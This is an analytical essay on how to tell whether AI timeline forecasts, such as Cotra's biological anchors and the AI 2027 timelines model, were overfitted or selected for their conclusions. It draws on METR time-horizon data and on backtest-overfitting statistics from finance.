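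His Open Philanthropy character gives one good answer, which is that the same method, applied in earlier years, would also have pointed to around 2050. Checking what the method would have given in earlier years is the right test. A rule of always forecasting 30 years ahead would have given 2040 in 2010 and 2050 in 2020, so a method that gave 2050 in both years would not be following that rule. But the test would be reliable only if the tester chose the 2010 inputs without using hindsight.

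Another reply is to question whether the law holds. The research group AI Impacts had collected past predictions and their dates, and Matthew Barnett drew the 30-year line on a graph of them, where it appeared to fit well. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy objected that people who look at such a graph tend to ignore the outliers, so Barnett ran a regression and agreed that the resulting trend line didn't look great for the law. A regression of predicted year on publication year would have a slope of 1 if every forecast were exactly 30 years ahead, and a slope of 0 if every forecaster expected the same year.

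Recent forecasts fit the law even less well. Under a 30-year rule, forecasts made in 2026 would centre on 2056. Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, puts current opinion between the late 2020s and the 2040s, except among people who expect today's approach to AI to fail.

Even a loose cluster of forecasts needs explaining. Scott Alexander (2022), in *Biological Anchors*, was uneasy that four of Cotra's six models gave dates within 20 years of 2050 even though her estimates of required computation spanned 17 orders of magnitude. Her median was 2052, the same as that of the forecasting site Metaculus, and a survey of 352 AI experts gave 2062. Alexander suggested that the forecasts may agree because sound methods all approach the truth, or because everyone is drifting toward a date that feels reasonable.

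Cotra's models give similar dates partly because of arithmetic. After 2025 she expected spending on the largest training run to double every two years, the price of computation to halve about every 2.5 years, and algorithmic progress to halve the computation required every two to three years. Together these multiply the effective supply of computation by about 2.5 a year. At that rate, a thousandfold difference in the computation required changes the date by less than eight years. Very different estimates will give similar dates under almost any fast exponential growth, so the agreement can arise without anyone selecting parameters.

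The agreement with outsiders also has ordinary explanations. Alexander notes that Metaculus forecasters could have read Cotra's report, though the experts in the survey answered before it existed. Extreme views may also be underrepresented among published forecasts. Someone who expects AI in 200 years has little reason to write a forecast, and someone who expects it in two will soon be proved right or wrong.

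### What the biological-anchors report got wrong

Later data give some idea of whether Cotra's inputs looked chosen for their result. According to Alexander, forecasts like hers used 3.6-fold annual growth in effective computation, while actual growth was 10.7-fold by Epoch's figures. Most of the gap came from algorithmic progress, which ran at about 200% a year instead of the assumed 30%. He adds that her smaller errors all made the predicted date later. When John Crox put Epoch's figures into Tom Davidson's 2023 extension of her model, the predicted date moved from 2043 to 2030.

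Selecting parameters to give a respectable, distant date would produce errors that all delay the date, but so would general caution, and Cotra described hers. She wrote that algorithmic progress was the part of the model she had spent least time on. She relied mainly on one study, which found that the computation needed for an image-recognition task had halved every 16 months. She then lengthened the halving time because she expected slower progress on a task that researchers couldn't measure directly. She called the room for judgement "massive" and expected many readers to change her assumption. A reader in 2020 could have entered 16 months in her spreadsheet and seen the effect.

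She knew of only one other systematic study, so she can't have shopped for this number among dozens of published estimates. The size of her adjustment was still open to influence, and so were other inputs. The weights on the anchors were a weaker lever than they looked. Alexander found that keeping only the most plausible anchor, a human brain working on tasks of hours to days, barely changes the result, because the highest and lowest anchors cancel. (Critics reply in *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* that when two absurd estimates cancel, this is no reason to trust what lies between them.)

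A comment on that critique describes a kind of selection that no run log would record. An institution can assign a forecast to someone who will sincerely reach a conclusion that doesn't shock it. The selection happens when the institution chooses the forecaster, who then discards no results. There is no evidence that this happened with Cotra's report. But a group of honest forecasts can be skewed in this way if the same few organisations commission most of them.

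### When the inputs change and the conclusion stays

Successive versions of one forecast are easier to compare than forecasts from different teams, because most of the model stays the same. If an author changes several inputs and the predicted date doesn't move, a reader should find out how the changes cancelled. The reader can start from the old version and substitute the new inputs one at a time, recording the predicted date after each. She should then repeat this in a different order, since the effect of one input often depends on the others.

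Suppose a revision makes four independent changes, each of which typically moves the date by two years in either direction. Together they would typically move it by four years, with about a 10% chance of leaving it within six months of the old date. One such revision is weak evidence that somebody was trying to keep the date unchanged, but three in a row would happen by chance only once in a thousand times.

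Most of the 23 climate models Knutti examined lacked some of the cooling effects of aerosols, and he calculated in advance what would happen if modellers added them. If the added effects reduced the forcing by just 0.5 watts per square metre, the simulated warming would no longer match the record. To restore the match through climate sensitivity alone, modellers would have to raise the average sensitivity from about 3.2°C to at least 5.2°C. If later versions had lower forcing but still matched the record, a reader would know to look for another change of about that size.

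Offsetting changes may be innocent if one revision caused both. Improving how a climate model handles clouds may alter both the aerosol effect and the climate sensitivity, because both depend partly on how the model handles water in the atmosphere. An AI forecaster who switches to harder test tasks may measure shorter horizons and also justifiably require a shorter horizon for the same job. Changes can also cancel by luck. Alexander replaced Cotra's anchor weights and four of her other inputs with values he preferred. Some of these changes made the date earlier and others made it later, so her median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. The corrections to the AI 2027 model, described in the worked case below, also need to be examined step by step.

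### When every change points the same way

In 2022, Cotra moved her own median to 2040. She listed several changes that shortened her timeline and attributed them mainly to further thought and conversation rather than to events in the world. The direction of the update can't show whether she was correcting mistakes or following her colleagues, whose views were shifting the same way. Epoch's later figures do suggest that her original inputs were too slow.

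The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, published a more detailed set of changes in April 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) concerns the "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work. Daniel Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They listed four main reasons:

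- They switched to the newer version of METR's time-horizon data.
- They added three newly tested models, Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.
- They shortened the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 months (Kokotajlo) or 4.5 months (Lifland).
- Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon that he thinks an automated coder needs from three years to one.

All four changes bring the date forward, but they aren't independent. The group shortened the doubling time largely because of the newer data and the new models. That leaves closer to two independent changes than four, and two will often move the date in the same direction by chance.

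Kokotajlo's reduction of the required horizon needs the most scrutiny because it wasn't based on a measurement. He attributed it to how impressive Opus 4.6 was. If the model proved more useful in practice than its measured horizon suggested, a shorter horizon may well be enough, and the change is sound. But if he was impressed by the long horizon itself, he counted the same evidence twice, because he had already used it to shorten the doubling time.

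The simple model from the earlier table gives a rough estimate of the cut's effect. With a one-hour horizon today and a constant doubling time, the old values give 69 months and the new ones 44. The shorter doubling time accounts for 16 to 19 months of the difference and the lower requirement for 6 to 9, depending on which change is applied first. The group's own model also includes accelerating growth, so its figures will differ, but anyone can check the effect by entering the old three-year requirement on the group's website. Lifland's median moved by at least as much as Kokotajlo's with no such cut on the list, so a shift of that size didn't require one. Kokotajlo announced the change and gave a reason, so it isn't undisclosed selection, even if a reader finds the reason unconvincing.

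The group plans to update every quarter and has said that its dates will move in both directions. A longer history would also let readers check whether the average change in its probabilities is close to zero. It should be, because a forecaster who expects to raise her probability next quarter should raise it now. An honest forecaster can still have long runs in one direction, because the probability that something will happen by 2030 falls a little in every uneventful quarter and jumps after a rare surprise.

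A reader can also compare how far the data moved with how far the conclusion moved. A commenter on the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* did this for another forecaster who had also revised his dates. On the latest trend, one-month time horizons at 80% reliability would arrive only about six months sooner than the forecaster had previously expected, yet he had brought his median for full automation forward by two years. When asked what explained the rest of the shift, he said he now expected faster progress, more help from AI in AI research, and time-horizon growth that starts accelerating earlier.

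## Checking the forecast against later data

Data that arrive after publication can't have influenced which runs the authors kept. If they kept runs partly because those runs happened to follow the errors in the old data, the forecast should fit the new data less well, because the new errors will be different. A reader who waits a year can measure how much worse the fit gets and compare that with what statistical theory predicts.

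### How much accuracy a fitted model loses

Suppose a forecaster has *n* measurements, each with error variance σ², and fits a linear model with *p* adjustable parameters. If the model has the right form, its expected squared errors are

$$\text{old data: } \sigma^2\left(1-\frac{p}{n}\right) \qquad \text{new data at the same points: } \sigma^2\left(1+\frac{p}{n}\right)$$

Fitting makes the curve follow some of the chance error in the old data. This lowers the curve's error on those data but raises its error on new data, because it pulls the curve slightly away from the truth. With 11 measurements and three fitted parameters, the expected squared error is 1.75 times as large on new data as on old. With six parameters, it is 3.4 times as large. A run that the forecaster fixed in advance has no fitted parameters (*p* = 0), so its expected squared error is the same on old and new data.

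Testing a fit at the same points means measuring the same systems again. A forecast has to predict beyond its data, where the expected error is larger. Suppose a trend is fitted to 11 evenly spaced measurements with noise variance σ², then used to predict a point half the record's length past its end. The expected squared error there is 2.0σ² for a straight line. For a curve with a third parameter that lets growth accelerate, it is 11.4σ², about 16 times the curve's expected squared error on the data used to fit it, even if the true trend has exactly that shape.

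The two formulas also cover a search by hand if *p* is the number of degrees of freedom the whole search used. Later data can therefore test a forecaster's claim that she fitted nothing, because if the claim is true, her errors should be about as large after publication as before.

The test is weak when there are few new points. With 11 old measurements and 4 new ones, an unfitted forecast has a 5% chance of a mean squared error at least 3.4 times as large on the new data as on the old. If the authors had fitted three parameters to the old data, the chance would be about 20%, ignoring the extra error from extrapolation. An increase that large multiplies the odds that the authors fitted parameters by about four, but it can't distinguish an undisclosed search from unreported calibration, which would cause the same increase.

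Choosing runs for their conclusion doesn't necessarily cause this kind of fall. If a forecaster kept only the runs that gave early dates, later data should tend to show slower progress than she predicted, regardless of how well her runs matched the past.

### The best of many trials

Investment researchers have studied this fall in performance on later data especially closely, because they can easily test a trading rule on past prices and they lose money if it stops working. They usually score a rule by its Sharpe ratio, which is its average return divided by the standard deviation of its returns. A rule with no skill has a true Sharpe ratio of zero, but its measured ratio varies by luck. The highest measured ratio among 10 independent unskilled rules will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above zero, rising to about 2.5 for 100 rules and 3.2 for 1,000. With five years of returns,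 the standard deviation of the measured annual ratio is about 0.45, so the best of 100 unskilled rules should have a measured ratio of about 1.1.

In *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) generated 1,000 days of random prices, which contained no pattern to find, and searched 8,800 versions of a rule that trades on certain days of the month. The best version had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. A standard test, which assumes a single trial, gave a probability of less than 1% that the rule's true Sharpe ratio was below zero.

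The deflated Sharpe ratio corrects for the search:

$$\text{DSR} = \Phi\left(\frac{SR - SR_0}{\text{standard error of } SR}\right)$$

Here *SR* is the measured ratio, *SR*₀ is the ratio expected from the best of *N* unskilled trials, and Φ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. The winning rule in the example was 2.83 standard errors above zero. The best of 8,800 independent unskilled trials would reach about 3.8 on average, which gives the rule a deflated ratio of 0.17. With only five independent trials, the same rule would score 0.95 and appear skilled. Many of the 8,800 versions overlap, so the effective number of trials is between 5 and 8,800, and the accuracy of the correction depends on how well *N* is estimated.

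The probability of backtest overfitting measures how reliable the whole selection process is. It is the probability that the version with the best results on the data used for choosing will rank below the median on other data. Bailey and his co-authors estimate it as follows:

1. Put the results of every version tried into a table, with a column for each version and a row for each period.
2. Divide the rows into an even number of blocks, such as 16.
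3. Take 8 of the blocks and find the version that did best on them.
4. Rank that version against all the others on the remaining 8 blocks.
5. Repeat this for all 12,870 ways of choosing 8 blocks from 16, and count how often the winner falls below the median.

For the random prices, the probability of overfitting was 55%, so choosing the past winner was no better than choosing at random. The team then added a real monthly pattern to the prices. The best rule's Sharpe ratio was similar, at 1.54, but the probability of overfitting fell to 13%.

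Published AI forecasts rarely include the information that either method needs. The deflated ratio needs the number of trials, and the split-sample method needs the full results of every trial. Bailey and colleagues warn that the split-sample method underestimates overfitting if researchers hide their failed trials. This method also needs a long record. METR's 11 state-of-the-art models could fill four small blocks, which can be split in only six ways.

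A reader with the model's code could draw 200 settings herself and apply the split-sample method to them. This would show how badly a search through the model would overfit, but not whether the authors ran such a search.

Researchers often hold back the last part of the old data to test a forecast instead of waiting for new data. This is a poor substitute because they already know roughly what happened in that period, and that knowledge can shape the model. Bailey's team also cites advice against using the method on samples of fewer than 1,000 observations.

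Sealing the data works better, but the cause of a drop in performance can still be unclear. In *Conformal Kelly*, Ryan (2026) sealed off all data after 2021 and had an AI agent search about 200 versions of an investment rule on data from 2016 to 2021. The two finalists grew by 28.5% and 25.8% a year in the search period but by only 8.5% and 7.0% in the sealed period, less than an equal-weight portfolio of the same funds without borrowing. Selection could explain much of this drop. But the whole loss occurred in 2022, when share prices fell, and Ryan thinks the simplest explanation for it is that the rule mostly held shares.

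### Time-horizon forecasts and what came next

Eight months after its original paper on time horizons, METR measured a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. This fell between the predictions from the seven-month and four-month doubling times, and inside the 95% interval of both. A forecaster could have picked either rate because of the date it produced, and this measurement would not have revealed that.

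In the same evaluation, METR forecast that the highest plausible horizon for OpenAI's models by April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes (the 97.5th percentile of its projections), assuming no break in the trend. In February METR measured Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, and in March it corrected this to about 12. The limit applied only to OpenAI's models, so this isn't a fair test of it. If it had covered every company, the February measurement would have exceeded it, but the corrected figure would not.

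Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, published a forecast in January 2026 and explained within two months why it was going wrong. Her median for the best 50% horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she showed what different growth rates would have given, starting from five hours in January:

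| Doubling time | Period it comes from | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 212 days | 2019 to 2025 | 16 hours |
| 118 days | Since 2024 | 43 hours |
| 3.5 months | 2025 only | 54 hours |

Opus 4.6 then reached a horizon of 12 hours in February. Even if the horizon doubled only every seven months after that, it would be about 32 hours by December. Cotra now guessed that the actual figure would be over 100 hours. She said she had relied on a rule of thumb of two doublings a year and had mostly left the faster 2025 rate out of her earlier forecast.

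From outside, a forecaster who honestly underestimated progress looks the same as one who chose a slow rate on purpose. But other forecasters also underestimated progress. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that Opus 4.5 and then Opus 4.6 both exceeded its author's expectations. When forecasters who chose their settings separately make the same kind of error, unexpected progress is a better explanation than selection by any one of them.

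The size of her miss will also be hard to judge, because it depends on whether her range already allowed for measurement error. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Suppose METR measured 100 hours in December, with the same relative error. On a logarithmic scale, that result would be about 2.4 standard deviations above her median if her range allowed for measurement error, which would be a clear miss. If it didn't, the result would be only about 1.6 standard deviations above, which would not be a clear miss.

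### When the measurements change

In January 2026 METR replaced its set of test tasks. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, which took the total from 170 to 228. It also moved to different testing software, though it attributes only a small part of the changes in its estimates to this. Estimates for older models mostly fell and those for newer ones rose:

| Model or trend | Old tasks | New tasks |
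|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

A forecast of 138 minutes for GPT-5's horizon would have been correct on the old tasks and 36% too low on the new ones. The growth rates differ even more. The doubling time is 109 days on the old tasks, or about tenfold growth in a year, and 89 days on the new ones, or about seventeenfold. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the new trend measures a slightly different quantity.

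The March 2026 correction changed the numbers again, this time lowering recent ones. Between a 2025 forecast and its 2026 test, the measured horizon could therefore rise because AI had improved, which is all the forecast was about, but it could also rise because the tasks changed or fall because METR fixed its model.

The best remedy is to grade a forecast on its original scale. This is possible up to Opus 4.5, because METR published both old and new estimates for several models. For later models, a reader can recalculate the forecast by applying its original method to the revised estimates for the older models. The difference between the original and recalculated forecasts shows how much of a miss comes from the change in measurement. Hits need the same check, because a revision can also turn a miss into a hit.

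METR considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. It had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. According to Planned Obsolescence, Opus 4.6 had already solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours at least once in six attempts. METR also doesn't measure every model, and the models it listed as unmeasured in May included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The best measured horizon may therefore be well below that of the best system, which would make slow forecasts look more accurate than they are.

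### How AI 2027's predictions scored

The AI Futures Project graded its own AI 2027 predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each quantity, it calculated a pace, where 1 means that reality moved as fast as the scenario. It put the overall pace at about 0.65 and judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on track.

| Measure | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
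| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annual revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company's value reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | OpenAI's value in October 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Central run of the model | Pace of 1.04 |
| 80% time horizon | Curve on the published graph | Pace of 0.66 |

The last two rows show opposite results for the same measurements because the authors drew the curve on their graph incorrectly. A reader who checked the graph would find that the forecast clearly missed, but the model's central run was almost exactly right. A reader has to decide which version of a forecast she is testing before she grades it.

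The overall figure also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Averaging by category gave between 0.58 and 0.66, but the 15 individual predictions had a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, which was mostly on pace, and the authors averaged by category to keep those seven from dominating the result. They used the less flattering figure in their headline, which counts slightly in their favour.

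By August 2026 the grade had risen. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) puts the pace at roughly 0.7 to 0.9. But the group had also dropped old predictions, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores and late-2025 computing power. Leaving out the SWE-bench result would raise the average, while leaving out the computing predictions may have lowered it. The higher grade alone therefore doesn't show that progress sped up.

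Another cause of the low score for AI's effect on the speed of software research is that, after publication, the authors lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025. Part of the apparent shortfall therefore predates the forecast period, but it shows up as slow progress in the pace figure.

A pace below 1 is consistent with selecting settings for an early date, but optimism or an unforeseen event would also produce it. In a separate survey, forecasters predicted that the best SWE-bench score would reach 88% by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 81%. They overshot too, although they had no need to defend AI 2027's conclusion. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* argues that forecasters as a group shouldn't change their minds much because they overshot. It also found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to make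 more aggressive benchmark forecasts, so the same sincere belief can lead someone to predict both an early date and a high benchmark score.

A detailed scenario is also awkward to score as a forecast, because it can be wrong without every author's own forecast being wrong. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's overall timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. They wanted it to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. Lifland's own median for a superhuman coder was 2030, while their timelines model gave December 2028.

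Qualitative predictions leave a grader even more discretion. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra scored ten of her own and concluded that AI was reaching milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. One was that AI would write a paper good enough for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal. AI systems had since settled more than a dozen open questions, but several people told her that the systems still couldn't explain the work well enough to write the paper. She counted the prediction as beaten "in spirit", but a stricter grader might not.

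### How much a miss or a hit should count

A single result should usually change a reader's estimate only a little. In the earlier example, an 80% interval published at half its correct width missed 52% of the time instead of 20%, so a miss multiplies the odds of this kind of selection by 2.6, and a hit multiplies them by 0.6. A reader who started with a 10% probability of such selection should move to 22% after a miss or about 6% after a hit.

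Even this is probably too much, because honest forecasters are often overconfident. If their 80% intervals miss 40% of the time, a miss multiplies the odds by only 1.3 and raises the reader's probability from 10% to less than 13%. A hit lowers it to 8%.

An early match with the data is especially weak evidence for parameters that matter later. AI 2027's accelerating formula makes each doubling of the time horizon 10% shorter than the last. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the horizon after a year is only 21% longer than under constant growth, a difference of about half a standard error in METR's measurement of Opus 4.5. But the 10% shortening brings a 256-hour horizon forward by 16 months. Someone could choose it for that conclusion and still easily pass a check after one year. After two years the two curves would differ by a factor of 3.7, so the check would be more informative.

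A miss deserves more weight if other forecasters with the same information avoided it. The reader can compare the forecast with a simple rule that its authors couldn't have tuned, such as METR's published trend as of the forecast date. If both miss by the same amount, the world probably changed. If the rule keeps working but the forecast's more elaborate model fails after fitting past data much better, overfitting becomes a serious possibility.

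Several misses count as separate evidence only if they are independent. Three independent misses, each multiplying the odds of undisclosed selection by 2.6, would raise a reader's probability of it from 10% to 66%. But one slowdown in AI progress could make a time horizon, a benchmark score and a company's value all fall short of the forecast, and the reader should then count them as little more than one miss.

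Authors' disclosures about their method can be more useful than a score. In the August update, the AI Futures group wrote that they had tried not to look at the results while choosing their new parameters, with the exception that Lifland had seen the output of a simplified model before setting some of his. Outsiders can't verify this, but they couldn't have learned it from any later measurement either.

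## A worked case: the AI 2027 timelines model

The AI 2027 timelines model is a useful case because the model, its code, a long critique by titotal and the team's reply are all public. Readers can check which problems were visible in the figure, which could be found only in the parameter table or the code, and which were found only because somebody asked. Nothing in the public record shows that the team searched through parameter settings without disclosing it.

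### The forecast of April 2025

In the AI 2027 scenario, a company develops a "superhuman coder" in March 2027. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when this might really happen. It defines a superhuman coder as an AI that does the coding involved in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 copies of it per human research engineer on 5% of its computing power.

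The AI 2027 timelines model has two versions. The simpler one, called time-horizon extension, uses the accelerating formula in 40% to 45% of its runs, a constant doubling time in about half, and a slowing trend in the rest. It then adds a few months for the system to become fast and cheap, and shortens the whole timeline to account for AI's help with research.

Lifland gives more weight to the other version, benchmarks and gaps. It starts from the date when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks, and adds an estimate of the time needed to overcome each remaining obstacle, such as working in very large codebases. Forecasters from FutureSearch also supplied estimates for this version. The table gives each median, with the 80% interval in brackets.

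| Method | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon extension | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | None |
| Benchmarks and gaps | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| Overall judgement | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

The forecast's summary printed all of these together. Anyone keeping only the results that supported 2027 could easily have left out FutureSearch's 2032 result, so its inclusion is some evidence against selection based on the conclusion.

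### The figure and its caption

The scenario's website illustrated the forecast with a graph of past 80% horizons and a curve rising through them. In June 2025 titotal compared the graph with METR's data and found that it omitted the two oldest points, GPT-2 and GPT-3, and showed the newest system, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 30 minutes instead of 15. Readers can find both problems with only the graph and METR's published data. They can also find the second by checking the graph against the parameter table, which gives the correct 15 minutes.

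The missing points matter more, because the curve fits worse when they are included. The team told titotal that it had left them out because such short horizons mean little. It later added that METR had measured the oldest systems on a special set of very short tasks, a different kind from those used for newer systems. The team thinks GPT-3's 80% horizon should be about zero, not the two seconds on METR's chart.

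That is a respectable reason to drop the points, and it doesn't depend on how well they fit. But the graph still included GPT-3.5, at eight seconds, although the team has similar doubts about that measurement. A cutoff between two and eight seconds needs justification, and the omission wasn't noted on the graph. This was an undisclosed choice of data that improved the fit, though there is an honest explanation for most of it.

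According to the caption, each doubling of the horizon gets 15% easier, but the model used 10%. In the earlier grid of 16 settings, the difference brought a ten-year horizon forward by nine months. Anyone who compared the caption with the parameter table could have noticed the mismatch in April. *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders*, an early copy of the write-up posted on the Alignment Forum, already gives 10%. Early copies are worth finding because the team has since edited the version on its website, though it marks the significant changes.

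The curve didn't match its caption either. By titotal's reading of the graph, the horizon took about a year and a half to go from 8 to 16 seconds, then a year to go from 16 to 30. The doubling time had fallen by a third, far more than the caption's 15%. The team eventually traced this to a bug in the plotting code, which made each doubling of the logarithm of the horizon 15% easier, rather than each doubling of the horizon itself.

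The team replied that it chose 15% so that the curve would reach a superhuman coder at roughly the right time for the scenario. The curve showed a simplified version of the model that left out AI's help with research, and the higher percentage made up for this. This is the closest example in the record to selection on the conclusion, because the team set a parameter by the date it produced and didn't tell readers in the caption.

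However, the curve illustrated a scenario whose date was already set, and none of the published medians or probabilities came from it. The larger problem was that Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, called the curve AI 2027's prediction. Kokotajlo also compared new measurements with it, although he added that it was much too early to judge.

### A curve from outside the model

titotal also looked for the curve in the simulation code and found no trace of it. Lifland then confirmed that the model hadn't produced it and that the team had meant it only to give a rough sense of the forecast. Access to the code was enough to raise the question, but only Lifland could say where the curve came from. An assessor can therefore gain something at any level of access by writing to the forecasters.

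Of all the findings, this one looks most like selection on fit. The curve shown to the public followed the plotted points closely. When titotal rebuilt the model's central runs, the accelerating run matched past data badly and the constant-doubling run matched it only loosely. A suspicious reader might conclude that the team had hidden its real runs and shown a curve that fit better.

According to the team, Lifland had planned to replace the sketch with a real run but ran out of time before publication. The team accepts that it should have replaced the sketch or labelled the curve clearly, and it has apologised for the plotting bug. It still thinks titotal overestimates the importance of the mistake, because it never said the graph came from the timelines model and most people who saw the graph didn't know the model existed.

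The team later compared the curve with actual runs of the model that reach a superhuman coder in March 2027. The published curve lies at the edge of this group, climbing faster during 2025 but reaching a similar level at the start of 2027. With the plotting bug fixed, the curve lies well inside the group.

The published curve was therefore harder to match in 2025 than the model's output, and when the team graded its predictions, the model's central run did much better than the curve. The team says it had understated its own case by comparing new data with the wrong line. This makes a deliberate swap less plausible, because a forecaster trying to impress people would be unlikely to choose a curve that would probably miss within months. But the team could still have liked the curve partly because it fit the earlier data points so closely.

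### The parameter table

Like the 10%, the starting horizon was an important number with no range. It was exactly 15 minutes in every run. The April write-up gives both as single values, so a reader could find them without the code.

The team replied that using a range for the starting horizon would be reasonable but wouldn't change much, which is probably right. If the true horizon were half or double the assumed one, the forecast date would move by one doubling time, about 4.5 months at the central rate. That is small compared with Lifland's 80% interval for this version of the model, which ran from October 2025 to 2039.

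The 10% seems more serious, since changing it can move the date by years. But when Lifland gave it a range in May 2025, his median moved by only one month, presumably because a range around a similar central value adds both earlier and later runs, which roughly cancel at the median. Leaving out the range therefore mainly made the forecast look more certain than it should have. The choice of 10% as the central value matters much more, and adding a range doesn't justify that choice.

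The team also answered the complaint that the formula reaches infinity on the same day even if AI starts from a horizon of nanoseconds. It said that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also make the first doubling take longer, because doublings get easier with capability rather than with time. This defence is coherent, and Lifland had already made a similar point in May about the probability of acceleration. But the simulation lets users change either number alone. Someone running a multiverse analysis should therefore vary the two together, because otherwise the analysis will include combinations that the team considers contradictory.

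RE-Bench raises a different problem. The write-up fits an S-shaped curve to the best AI scores so far, assumes that scores will level off at around 2.0, and predicts that AI will reach 1.5 in 2026. (The team takes 1.5 to be roughly what the best human would score.) titotal found that the code never uses this result. It uses a range that each forecaster chose:

| Source | 80% range for reaching 1.5 |
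|---|---|
| Fitted curve, as titotal read it | Early 2026 to early 2027 |
| Lifland | September 2025 to January 2031 |
| Jurkovic | August 2025 to November 2026 |

titotal first wrote that the team had left these ranges out of the write-up, then corrected himself, because they were in its section on RE-Bench. A careful reader of the write-up could therefore have seen that they differed from the fitted curve. The code was needed only to confirm that the curve played no direct part in the simulation.

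The team says the curve informed the ranges but didn't determine them, and that forecasters should adjust a fitted trend when they have reason to doubt it. It also points out that the two forecasters gave different ranges, which couldn't have happened if both had simply used the curve. It has since reworded the text to make this clearer.

The defence is reasonable, but it doesn't explain Jurkovic's range. The write-up departs from the curve on the grounds that early 2025 had brought no new record scores, which should make the date later. Lifland's range does extend much later, but Jurkovic's starts and ends earlier than the curve's. He could have chosen it for the conclusion it gave, or he could have sincerely expected fast progress and not written that down.

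The team also wrote that changing the assumed ceiling didn't affect the forecast much. They had tried ceilings about 0.25 above and below 2.0, all higher than the target of 1.5. As titotal points out, AI would never reach the target with a ceiling of 1.4. The team later added the words "within this range". They reject titotal's fit, which put the ceiling close to the current score of about 0.6, because METR's reference solutions already score 1.0.

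### Running the model backwards

The most consequential error was in the code. The model assumes that AI already speeds up research slightly, by a factor of about 1.1, and that a superhuman coder would speed it up by a factor of 8.5 (Lifland's median). It has to fill in the values between. If *f* is the share of the progress toward a superhuman coder that AI has made since the start of the simulation, then the published code used

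$$v = 1.1 \times \left(\frac{8.5}{1.1}\right)^{f}$$

whereas Lifland had intended

$$v = 1 + 0.1 \times \left(\frac{7.5}{0.1}\right)^{f}$$

Both formulas start at 1.1 and end at 8.5, but halfway the published one gives 3.06 and the intended one gives 1.87. The model therefore overstated how much AI would help along the way.

titotal exposed the problem by running the model into the past, where *f* is negative. The published formula then falls below 1, and he got a factor of about 0.6 for 2022. That would mean AI tools had made research much slower than having no AI at all. Jurkovic had written that AI tools sped up algorithmic progress by 3% to 30% between 2022 and 2024, so the model contradicted one of its own forecasters.

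The team agreed that this was a bug. It said it hadn't tested how well the model reproduced past horizons before publishing, and would have caught the mistake if it had. This is the best evidence in this case that the parameters weren't selected for fit. Someone searching for settings that matched the past would have had to look at the backcast, and would have been unlikely to keep a version in which the accelerating runs fitted so badly.

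With the bug fixed, those runs match the past much better, which the team attributes largely to luck. A reader who saw only the corrected model might suspect tuning. The original code gives some support to Lifland's account of what he intended, because it stored each speed-up with 1 already subtracted, which would make little sense for the published formula. Before looking at the corrected backcast of research speed, the team also collected six people's estimates of how much AI had helped in earlier years, and the corrected model's results were close to those estimates. All six were colleagues or collaborators, so this wasn't an independent test.

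The team adds that backcasts shouldn't settle the argument, because METR's trend has few points and combines three sets of tasks. That is fair, but it applies equally to the graph on the website, which encouraged readers to judge the forecast by its fit with the same points.

### Runs chosen for their date

While corresponding with titotal, Lifland wrote code to compare the website's curve with real runs of the model. He kept only the runs that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, the scenario's date, and drew them with that curve on top. He disclosed this selection. It is sensible to ask what path the time horizon would take if the scenario's date is right, and the plot shows this.

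Without that explanation, the plot would be badly misleading, because every run arrives in the same month and the model looks almost certain of the date. Lifland's original parameters gave about a 10% chance of arrival by October 2025 and 55% by the end of 2027. If the 45-point difference is spread evenly over the months between, each month gets about 1.7 points, so the plot probably shows roughly one in sixty of the model's runs.

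A reader with only the unlabelled figure could not prove that its maker had filtered the runs, because a very confident forecaster might produce the same picture. With the parameter table, she could sample her own settings and see how widely the dates vary. If the caption described the curves as 20 random runs, the chance of all 20 arriving in one particular month would be practically zero. With the code, she could reproduce the plot. The AI 2027 repository lets anyone rerun both the April and May versions with their own parameters.

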